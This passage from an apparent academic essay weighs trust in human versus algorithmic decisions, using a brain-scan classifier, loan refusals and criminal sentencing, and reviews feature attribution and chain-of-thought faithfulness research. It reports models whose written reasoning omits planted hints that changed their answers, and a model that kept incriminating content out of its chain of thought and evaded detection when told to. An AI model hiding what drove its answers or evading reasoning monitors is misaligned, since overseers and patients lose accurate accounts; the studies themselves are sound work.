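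In the scan case, an engineer could digitally remove the mass from 1,000 scans and run the classifier on all of them overnight. The neuroradiologist would need about 183 hours to read them, and he would soon realise he was being tested. The hospital could still run a few experiments on him, such as slipping some scans he read last year into his list to see whether he reads them the same way twice.

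Reruns can mislead. Removing the mass from a scan may leave a hole that looks unlike any real brain, and the label may change for that reason alone. Changing an applicant's recorded sex will not reveal much if the program's input also shows that she went to a women's college. Even so, the ability to rerun algorithms is a good reason to require more access to the evidence behind their outputs than we require from people, because reruns show which features of a case affected the output and take very little effort. The engineer can do them and report the results to the patient. If nobody at the hospital or the developer has done so, the patient has some reason to wonder what else they have left undone.

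### One standard, different evidence

Whether people and algorithms should meet the same standard is a separate question from whether the same evidence would show that they meet it. For example, a government may want bad drivers and bad brakes to be equally rare causes of accidents, but it checks them differently, by testing drivers and inspecting cars.

Much of the dispute over double standards is about evidence. Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software updates with the courses doctors take to stay current. Günther and Kasirzadeh apply one principle, that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible, but reach different requirements for humans and algorithms because different degrees of transparency are feasible for each. The two papers still disagree about transparency beyond what people need in order to trust an output. Günther and Kasirzadeh would require it by default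 if it takes little effort to provide, while Zerilli and colleagues think that too much detail makes explanations worse. Both can be right, since an engineer looking for faults can use details that would only confuse a patient.

The patient can therefore apply one standard to both readings of her scan. She could rely on the neuroradiologist because of his training and how often surgeons have confirmed his reports, and because a colleague could go through the images with him. Before relying on the classifier, she would want to know that the hospital has tested it on its own machines and on unusual scans, has repeated the tests since the last update, and has someone responsible for it. She would also want a reader who isn't prone to the same errors to check the label.

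She asks for more tests of the classifier because people know less in advance about how it might fail. If the hospital has done all this and the classifier is wrong less often than the neuroradiologist on scans like hers, she has at least as much reason to believe its label as his report. She may have more reason if nobody has compared his reports with what surgeons found.

### A model that answers questions

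Suppose the hospital replaces the classifier with a language model that can also read scans, such as Neuro-VL. The patient asks why it diagnosed a meningioma rather than a cancer that has spread from elsewhere. It replies that the mass is attached to the membrane around the brain, and that a strip of membrane beside it has thickened. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation. It compares two possibilities, mentions only what matters, and lets her ask another question.

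The model now seems to meet the human standard in the same way a person would. If the neuroradiologist looks at the scan and sees the thickened strip, she has a good reason to believe the diagnosis, and it doesn't matter that a program pointed out the strip. If nobody checks the scan, the reply is only as reliable as the model's record of describing scans correctly. A model that learned from doctors' reports might mention a thickened strip because reports of meningiomas often do. An engineer could test this by removing the strip from the image and repeating the question. If the reply still mentioned the strip, the hospital would know that this reason had not come from the scan.

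Peters's contrast between people and algorithms is also less sharp for a language model. The model's earlier replies are part of the text from which it produces the next one, so a reason it has given can influence its later replies. But this influence ends with the conversation unless somebody stores the text and feeds it back to the model. By contrast, a neuroradiologist who has told one patient that the thickened strip was decisive can expect a colleague to remind him of it when he reads the next patient's scan.

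The model may also become less definite about the tumour if the patient writes that she is terrified of surgery. The hospital could test for this by running the same scan 200 times with a calm question and 200 times with a frightened one. If the model answered "meningioma" 190 times to the calm question and only 150 times to the frightened one, she would have reason to distrust any reassurance from it. The neuroradiologist might also soften bad news when he saw how frightened she was, but he would normally have written his report before they met.

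## What explanations reveal and how they affect trust

If nobody checks the scan for the thickened strip of membrane, the patient can treat that stated reason only as a clue to how the neuroradiologist or the program reads scans. The clue is useful only if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning it names the factors that produced the output. Most explanations are *post hoc*, given after the decision by the decision-maker or generated by a second method. Psychologists have tested people's explanations since the 1970s, and computer scientists now run similar tests on machines.

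### Why people say they chose

Nisbett and Wilson began the modern debate in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), where they argued that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher-order thinking. In their most famous experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They picked the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

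Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by drawing on general ideas about what would make someone choose as they did, rather than by looking inward and finding the cause. A better knit, for example, is a more sensible reason for preferring a pair of stockings than its place at the end of a table. On this theory, people's reports are often accurate, but only because the real cause is often obvious.

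Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they said people cannot report, and a reanalysis of one supporting study found clear evidence that people had some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper may be right that the rightmost pair felt smoother to her and wrong only about why. The experiment also cannot show which shoppers were influenced by position, since about a quarter of them would have picked that pair by chance.

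It is usually hard to prove that a stated reason is false, because nobody has an independent record of the true one. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. As Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes it, a researcher showed a participant photographs of two women, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs, and three times the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

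Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. Participants' reasons for the swapped photographs were as detailed and confident as those for the others. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. The same laboratory then tried the trick on shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half of the swaps even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

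The experiment shows that a listener can't tell from a sincere, detailed explanation alone whether it is true. It does not show that people invent the reasons for all their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) note in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme continued its work. So there is much less evidence about experts giving reasons in their own field than the article's fame might suggest.

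Unlike a shopper, the neuroradiologist learned to look for a thickened strip, uses the same criterion every week, and gives answers that have consequences if they are wrong. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, his explanations should usually be accurate, since the causes of his readings are mostly the ones his textbooks list. But his explanations may leave out other causes. If he glanced at the classifier's label before looking at the scan, or was less careful because it was the last scan of the day, he would probably still give the strip as his reason.

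### Measuring what an algorithm responds to

The bare classifier comes with no statement to believe or doubt, so engineers instead use *feature attribution*, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. The best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Both work by changing the input many times and recording the classifier's output, so neither requires anyone to look at the weights.

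To explain one label, LIME might divide the scan into 50 patches and make 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on all the copies, then fits a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up a number for each visible patch, giving most weight to the copies that differ least from the original. The patches with the largest numbers form the explanation. The formula approximates the classifier only for images close to the original, so it may be quite wrong about other scans.

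SHAP borrows an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings fairly among people who earned them together. Suppose that only the mass and the thickened strip matter, and that the classifier's probability of a meningioma is as follows:

- 10 per cent with both hidden
- 40 per cent with only the mass visible
- 20 per cent with only the strip visible
- 94 per cent with both visible

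If the mass appears first, it adds 30 points and the strip then adds 54. If the strip appears first, it adds 10 and the mass then adds 74. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the mass gets 52 points and the strip 32. Together these make up the full difference of 84 between 10 and 94 per cent. In general, with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

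where *v* is the classifier's output when only a given set of features is visible, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. With 50 patches there are more than half a million billion such sets, so in practice programs estimate the shares from a sample.

The calculation in the example is exact, but a doctor could easily misread it. Seeing that the strip contributed 32 points, she might expect the output to fall from 94 to 62 per cent without the strip, but it would fall to 40. The shares don't show that this classifier gives a high output only when both features are present. Neither method shows whether a feature *should* count, so someone who knows about brains still has to look at the highlighted patch.

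The simplest way to test an attribution is to cover the highest-scoring patches and see whether the output changes more than it does when random patches are covered. One weakness is that a scan with grey squares on it is unlike the images the classifier learned from. LIME and SHAP share this weakness because they also depend on the classifier's reactions to such images. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested related methods that draw heat maps from a network's internal calculations. They scrambled the network's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same map as before, so the map could not have been showing what the network had learned.

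Engineers can also test an explanation method on a program whose real basis they already know. Dylan Slack and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built programs that judged people by race, and designed them so that the explanations often named a harmless feature instead. An attribution is therefore better evidence when the developer had no reason to hide anything, or when an outside auditor has other ways to check it.

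### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone can read these written steps, known as a *chain of thought*, which feature attribution does not provide. But the model generates the steps as text, just as it generates the answer, and readers cannot see the computation that produces either.

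In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such reasoning mentions things that influence the answer. Richard Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

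In the patient's case, the hint might be a note in the referral letter that her family doctor suspects a meningioma. If that note changed the diagnosis but the model's reasoning covered only the mass, she would wrongly think that the model and her doctor had reached their opinions independently.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was 79.4 per cent for the stolen key but 35.5 per cent for the supposed earlier answer. Larger models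 were not clearly better at acknowledging hints than smaller ones.

R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and Young counted acknowledgement more generously. The counting method has a large effect on the results. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which began with a search for telltale words, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked first of the 12 models on this second measure, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh on the main one, with 68.3 per cent. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concludes that such percentages depend partly on how they are measured. A hospital would therefore need to know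 how a model's faithfulness score was produced before using it to decide what to buy.

Most patients would see only the final answer, not the reasoning. Using a rough count of keywords, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and the answer only 28.6 per cent. For one OpenAI model the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and would leave out a good deal anyway, so to test for suppression one would need to know how often answers also omit other important steps. Whatever the cause, a patient who reads only the answer is unlikely to learn about the hint.

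### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat an omission as a falsehood. Any account in ordinary language must compress a large computation, and it may describe part of the process correctly while leaving out the hint. They gave three small models hinted questions and drew 128 responses to each. When the hint was a professor's supposed endorsement of the answer, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had less than a 50 per cent chance. Extra attempts hardly increased the chance that the models would mention hints hidden in data tags or visual marks.

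They also replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases where it had not mentioned the hint. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. The reasoning therefore had some effect on the answers even when it left out the hint, which is a good reason not to dismiss it. But the patient gets one reply, not 16, and if that reply leaves out the one thing that changed her diagnosis, it will mislead her even if every sentence in it is accurate.

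*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) names the three properties at issue. Reasoning is *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, *sufficient* if it determines the answer, and *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. Tests that plant a hint in the prompt measure only completeness.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, came close to testing whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. In 21,238 trials, they took a question that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of that reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems. The type of mistake made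 far less difference than the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu conclude that the reasoning is mostly decorative on easy tasks but constrains the answer on hard ones.

"Decorative" may be too strong a word. A student who finds "2 + 2 = 7" in her notes might silently correct the mistake and carry on from 4, but she could still have been using the notes. The results also come from small models, and one of these, trained specifically for reasoning, passed on fewer of the planted mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a hospital should not test a model's explanations on textbook cases and then rely on them for difficult ones.

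### Explanations as predictions

Nobody knows the true cause of most outputs, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the results of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers that were not a maximum and a minimum. If those names had misled the model, neutral ones should prevent the mistake. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs.

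Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments of this kind and used them to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave another AI system a transcript of the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The system did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One of the tools made that connection explicit for just 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

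This counts against the idea that trust should increase with access to a system's workings, because the predictor saw more of the process but understood the output no better. The result has limits, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor experiment on the model, and the same kinds of tool have helped uncover behaviours that researchers had planted. In a second study, they trained models on the outcomes of their experiments. The models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, even in settings they had not trained on, but training them to explain that behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

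What researchers learn about one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to avoid detection, it succeeded in some tests. OpenAI stressed that the evidence came largely from such tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Looking for misconduct is a different task from explaining a diagnosis, but both depend on the written reasoning showing what influenced the model. A hospital that had checked one version's reasoning would have to check again after an upgrade, even if the new version gave better diagnoses.

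### More trust and better-placed trust

Even a faithful explanation may not help people judge when to trust an algorithm's output. Suppose doctors follow 70 per cent of a classifier's correct labels and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. After the hospital adds explanations, they follow 90 per cent of the correct labels and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. They now trust the classifier more but are no better at telling good advice from bad.

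The doctors' results may improve anyway. If each label is either "tumour" or "no tumour" and the classifier is right about 80 scans in 100, the explanations raise the doctors' score from 66 to 78, slightly below the 80 they would get by following every label. If the classifier is right about only 40 in 100, the same explanations lower their score from 58 to 54. A rise in trust is therefore not evidence that an explanation works.

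Most research has measured how much explanations raise trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched 1,305 papers from 2017 to 2024 and pooled the 90 that met their criteria. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, which means the two share only about 4 per cent of their variation. Roughly 78 per cent of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Because the explanations and users differed so much, the average is a poor guide to how one heat map will affect one surgeon's trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, so they measured how much people trusted a system, not whether they were right to.

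Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, cite experiments in which explanations left trust unchanged or reduced it. They suggest that a user may already trust the system completely, be unable to understand the explanation, or learn from it that the system has a fault. Trust should fall in the last case, so researchers who scored explanations by how much trust they produced would count one of the most useful effects of explanations as a failure.

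Kästner and colleagues think that explanations can still make a system more trustworthy by giving users a justification for believing that it works. In their example, a new cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to his oncologist friend, who has no insight into it. That would be true if the engineer's understanding were the only justification available, but an oncologist who had seen the results of a good trial might have better grounds than the engineer for believing that the system works.

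Ribeiro and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper on LIME that an explanation can reduce misplaced trust in a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Ten of the students said they trusted it. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that the classifier used, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

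Explanations of bad advice did not help clinicians in the same way. In an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps of the chest X-ray. Models with a built-in bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points could have been chance, even though the maps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

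The students had advantages over the clinicians. They had all studied machine learning, they saw ten predictions together, and the researchers asked them to judge the classifier. The clinicians were trying to diagnose one patient at a time. The students' classifier also made a more obvious mistake, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, while a coloured patch over a lung may look reasonable to someone who isn't thinking about how classifiers fail. This suggests giving explanations mainly to people whose job is to find faults in the system, who can then tell doctors what they find. A warning that the classifier is unreliable in patients over 80 would probably have helped the clinicians more than the maps did.

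### What patients and doctors ask for

When researchers ask patients and doctors what would make them trust an algorithm, few ask how it works inside. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) draws on 38 of 40 interviews about a program, then in development, to predict how long people with advanced heart failure would survive with an implanted pump. The 38 were with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators. Both patients and physicians talked mostly about accuracy. Some physicians would have accepted about 70 per cent, while others wanted more than 90. One patient said he would trust the figures if they came from real patients.

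The interviewees cared more about the data than about the calculations. One physician pointed out that if every patient in the records had received a pump, the program would have no basis for predicting what would happen to someone who refused one. He could raise this serious objection without knowing anything about the algorithm. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose distinguishing *source explainability* (where the data come from) from *function explainability* (how the algorithm processes them).

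Many interviewees wanted to know which factors had driven an estimate. One physician said that if the program advised against a pump he would normally recommend, he would find it hard to change his mind without seeing why. Other physicians did not mind a black box as long as it had done well in published tests on suitable patients.

These people were talking about a program they had not used, and what they said they would need may differ from what would sway them in a clinic. A survey also can't settle when trust is appropriate. But their questions were mostly good, and none required full access. They asked for reliability evidence, and some wanted output evidence when the program disagreed with a doctor, which is when it would help most in deciding between the two.

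People may also overestimate how much access they have to human reasoning. In *The Human Black-Box*, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a decision, such as a diagnosis from a scan. Participants then explained the process in detail and rated their understanding again. Explaining it lowered their ratings more when the decision-maker was human. Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that another person makes the decision the way they would themselves, and are less inclined to assume this about a machine.

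The fall in confidence shows that people had been more overconfident about their understanding of humans than of algorithms. They may still understand humans better, since the fall may have closed only part of the gap in confidence. Imagining oneself in another person's place works fairly well for guessing why a colleague went home early, but badly for guessing how a neuroradiologist reads a scan, because most people have never read one.

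### How the two kinds of explanation fail

Human and algorithmic explanations are both partial, but they go wrong differently. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's mistaken explanations tend to be plausible, because people fill the gaps with causes that make sense to them. Their listeners usually find the same causes plausible, so a false explanation will sound as good as a true one. Feature attribution doesn't favour plausible causes. It will highlight a corner of the image as readily as a tumour, which makes some faults easier to notice, but it doesn't show what the highlighted patch means. A language model's written reasoning may combine the weaknesses of both. It tends to sound sensible because the model learned from human writing, but the factor that changed the answer may be one that no person would think to mention.

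None of this supports accepting the neuroradiologist's explanation and rejecting the program's merely because he is human. It would be fairer to judge both by the test that Karvonen and colleagues use. The hospital could give a colleague the explanation of a reading, describe a change to the scan, and ask her to predict the new reading. If she predicts no better with the explanation than without it, she has learned nothing from it about how the reader works, though it may still point to something on the scan that she can check for herself.

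The hospital could run this test far more often on the classifier than on the neuroradiologist. If the colleague correctly predicted the neuroradiologist's readings of 20 altered scans, the colleague's true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. If a program applied the explanation's rule to 2,000 scans and correctly predicted all the classifier's labels, that upper limit would fall to about 0.15 per cent. However, the neuroradiologist's result would probably stay informative for years, while the classifier's would apply only until the next update.

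## What the person subject to a decision is owed

A patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis. If good tests show that a classifier is reliable on scans like hers, she has little reason to complain that nobody can explain its label. People sentenced by a court or turned down by a bank may want more than a correct result.

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan of £8,000 to replace her car, and the bank's program refuses her. The bank once tested the program by lending to a random sample of the people it would have refused, and 90 in every 100 failed to repay. The nurse could accept all this and still say that the bank owes her reasons:

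1. People are entitled to contest decisions that seriously affect them, and to see that the grounds were acceptable.
2. They can do neither without reasons.
3. So decision-makers owe them reasons, however reliable the decisions are.

This is a claim about what the bank owes the nurse in fairness, and it leaves open whether she should believe the program's prediction. Conversely, a stranger who offers a racing tip owes nobody his reasons, but nobody has good reason to trust the tip. So if the nurse's argument succeeds, it shows that a bank can wrong people by withholding reasons they don't need in order to believe it, but not that trust in opaque algorithms is inappropriate.

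### Reasons for contesting a decision

According to Buijsman, a decision may be mistaken because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. If the program counted an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name, the nurse only needs to see her file. If it has no record of the better-paid job she starts next month, she needs to know what information it uses. But if it treats nurses on temporary contracts as unemployed, everything in her file may be accurate, and she can't object until somebody tells her how the program used the information in it. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanations when the objection is to the program's reasoning.

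The bank's test results imply that about ten in every 100 refusals are mistaken, and the nurse may be the only person who can show that hers is one of them. Contesting decisions can therefore make them more accurate.

Some philosophers think that decision-makers owe people reasons even when giving them would not improve the results. Buijsman discusses two of them, Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, which includes finding one's way through a system of rules and holding someone to account when it goes wrong. Lazar holds that those with power over others must exercise it legitimately, and that good results alone don't make it legitimate. Similarly, a grown woman whose father chose her job, flat and husband would have a complaint even if he chose very well.

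Robbins (2019) doubts that a general duty to explain makes sense. He argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that such people could write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning. But people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A bank knows that it should consider income and ignore race, but it may still need machine learning to work out how income, savings and past debts together predict repayment.

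Robbins also argues that a refused applicant gains little from an explanation. If the bank tells the nurse that her debts are too high for her income, she may not know whether that is a fair reason to refuse her. Cheon (2025) replies in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that an explanation can be necessary for judging a decision without being enough. The nurse could take the bank's explanation to a debt adviser, who would know what other banks accept but could do little for her without it.

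Buijsman thinks it is enough for somebody to be able to explain the final decision, even if the program itself can't be explained. He describes a health insurer whose program automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee assesses all other claims without help from the program. A customer whose claim fails can therefore get the employee's reasons, and nobody has to work out what the program did.

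This is a good arrangement for refusals, but sending a claim to the employee is also a decision. If the program sent most claims from one part of town for review, people there would wait longer for their money and more of them would have to answer questions. The employee's reasons for refusing a claim would not explain why the program sent it to her.

### Trusting an institution to decide for proper reasons

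Fairness bears on trust when people trust an institution to decide on proper grounds. The nurse may trust the bank to predict who will repay, and its test results are good evidence that it can. If she also trusts it not to hold her race against her, she needs some evidence about the grounds of its decisions. The test results are very little help with this, because a bank that did hold her race against her might predict repayment just as well.

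*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* develops this idea for police and courts. It adapts Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness to institutions, which may not have motives. In this version, an institution is trustworthy if it is competent and its rules and incentives are designed to make officials act as people count on them to. One example of failure is the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes including stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry found inadequate supervision, which would have made the department less trustworthy even if every officer had behaved well.

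To be fully trustworthy, an institution must also give people adequate reason to believe that it meets these conditions. Opaque algorithms make this difficult. Police could train a program on arrest records that reflect officers' prejudices, then point out that the program never receives anyone's race. If outsiders can't examine the data or the program, a department that hasn't done this can't prove it. The paper concludes that opacity can undermine the trustworthiness of criminal justice institutions even when an algorithm is fair and more accurate than people. The loss is greatest for Black Americans, who already have reasons to suspect discrimination.

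Outsiders could still compare the program's results for different races, as Maya Krishnan suggests, but that would catch only some of the unfairness. In an example from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, a program predicts reoffending partly from how early defendants left school. If black defendants left early because their schools were worse, the program turns an old injustice into a reason to treat them worse now. Comparing results might show that they get higher risk scores, but not that schooling was the reason. To discover that, someone would need to know which facts affect the score, though not everything about how the program calculates it.

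The paper also connects trustworthiness with legitimacy, an institution's right to use its power. In studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler, people who regarded legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law and asked the authorities for help. Police who lose public trust therefore hear from fewer witnesses and solve fewer crimes, which makes them less competent. So how people feel about an institution can affect whether it later deserves their trust.

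This is a good argument for some access, but it doesn't support the strong access thesis. The paper recommends regular audits by independent experts and limits on the trade secrecy that prevents them. Audits would not make a very complex program understandable to a defendant, or perhaps to anybody. But if she knew that independent experts had looked for discrimination, and had good reason to believe their findings, she would have evidence about the court that she could not have got from reading the code.

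### Justifying a decision and explaining it

A bank that gives reasons for a decision could tell people what led to the decision or what makes it a good one. Philosophers call the considerations that lead someone to act *motivating reasons*, and those that make the act right *normative reasons*. The two can differ, as when a man gives to a good charity only to impress his boss.

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people affected by algorithmic decisions need normative reasons, which let them understand why a decision is correct rather than how the system reached it. They imagine pairing an opaque program with a second one, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, that writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument need not match anything the opaque program did.

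They test this on a correct decision that seems to have a bad basis. Dave has advanced cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy could give him a few more years, but would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. He comes from a culture centred on food, and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, has overlooked this and is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which happens to correlate with what he values and with his risk of side effects.

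If the program revealed only the factors it used, Dave might think the advice was prejudiced and reject it, although it was right for him. If the second program cited how much he would miss food, he and Susan could ask whether that was true. Susan would then recommend palliative care for a good reason, whatever first made her think of it.

This is convincing in Dave's case. He knows better than anyone how much food matters to him, so he can judge the argument himself, just as a neuroradiologist can look for the mass that a classifier has reported. But the hospital still has reason to care that the program uses ethnicity. The next patient from Dave's ethnic group may not care about food and may want to live as long as possible. The program might recommend palliative care to him too, with an equally persuasive argument. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect an argument for a wrong decision to contain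 some mistake that an expert can catch. Susan would catch this mistake if she asked the patient what he wanted, but not if she shared the program's assumption.

Their bank example is harder for them. Sam, who is black, has a credit score of 680. The bank refuses him a loan and tells him his score is below 720. It typically refuses similar white applicants only if their scores are 660 or lower. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the reason it gives Sam looks good.

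Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that the bank has treated Sam unfairly. They think the remedy is to check whether the bank's justifications are consistent with one another, which doesn't require looking inside the program. An auditor might find 50 black applicants with scores between 660 and 720 who were all refused loans, and 50 similar white applicants who all got them. That would be strong evidence of discrimination, and Sam could use it to challenge the decision. But the example also shows that the bank owes Sam more than a justification of his own case, because no such justification could have revealed what was wrong.

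Justifications are also limited when more than one answer is acceptable. A good barrister could defend a sentence of either four or six years for the same offence. A defendant who gets six will want to know why he didn't get four, and he can't learn that from an argument that six is acceptable.

In a variation on the bank example, a banker applies a threshold of 700 to everyone, but the program that advises her uses 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the bank's procedure fair, because the banker follows the stated rule and could overrule the program if it rejected an Indian applicant with 705. Every decision so far has been correct, but whether people should trust the bank with the next applicant depends on whether she would notice such a mistake. There is reason to doubt that she would, since the recruiters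 put in less effort when they had a more accurate system. If she wouldn't, the bank has been fair only by luck, which doesn't make it trustworthy.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) concludes that people can trust a model nobody can explain, so long as it is justifiable. This seems right if people are trusting the model to give correct outputs and can assess the justifications, but it is less plausible if they are trusting an institution to treat similar people alike.

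Babic and Cohen had earlier called post hoc explanations "insincere", because they may not be faithful. In a review for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, Nicholson Price explains that a prisoner who gets a plausible but false reason for being refused parole won't know what to change before he applies again. People who compare their explanations may also discover that the institution gave them different rules. The same could happen with justifications if Sam showed his letter to a white friend with a score of 680. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that the prisoner needs to know what would persuade the human decision-maker, who will follow the justification, but this answer works only if a human really makes the decision.

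### Explanations for different people

Cheon thinks explanations have two purposes, which philosophers have wrongly treated as competing. The people affected by a decision need explanations to know whether their trust is warranted, and the people who make decisions with an algorithm's help need them to stay in control. If a program outputs "skin cancer" and the doctor doesn't know when to rely on it, she can't sensibly decide whether to overrule it, and it is hard to see how she can answer to her patient for the result.

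Cheon describes the duty to make algorithms explicable as *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. Greater accuracy may outweigh it in medical diagnosis, and speed may outweigh it in an emergency. Privacy may also outweigh it, since a full explanation of how an employer assessed a job applicant could reveal private information.

Like von Eschenbach, Cheon looks beyond the algorithm to the people and institutions around it, and holds that the whole arrangement must be competent and responsive to the interests of those it affects. Cheon argues that an opaque algorithm makes it impossible to tell what a decision was based on, and so to check that it was fair. This is overstated, because investigators can learn something about the basis for a decision by rerunning the program. But the distinction between purposes helps decide what to explain. The loan officer needs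 to know which kinds of applicant the program tends to get wrong, while the nurse needs to know what counted against her.

Da Silva argues that even if hospitals owe people reasons for decisions about their vital interests, it doesn't follow that medical AI must be explainable. He thinks that, on the most plausible version of that argument, people can demand only reasons why a hospital may use the AI at all. Such reasons are more adequate for a patient than for a defendant. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, however the AI arrived at its label. But a court owes a defendant a sentence based on proper grounds, and a general defence of the court's software doesn't show him that his sentence was.

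### How much access the law demands

*State v. Loomis* is the best-known case about a defendant's access to an algorithm. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treats its scoring method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he couldn't check it.

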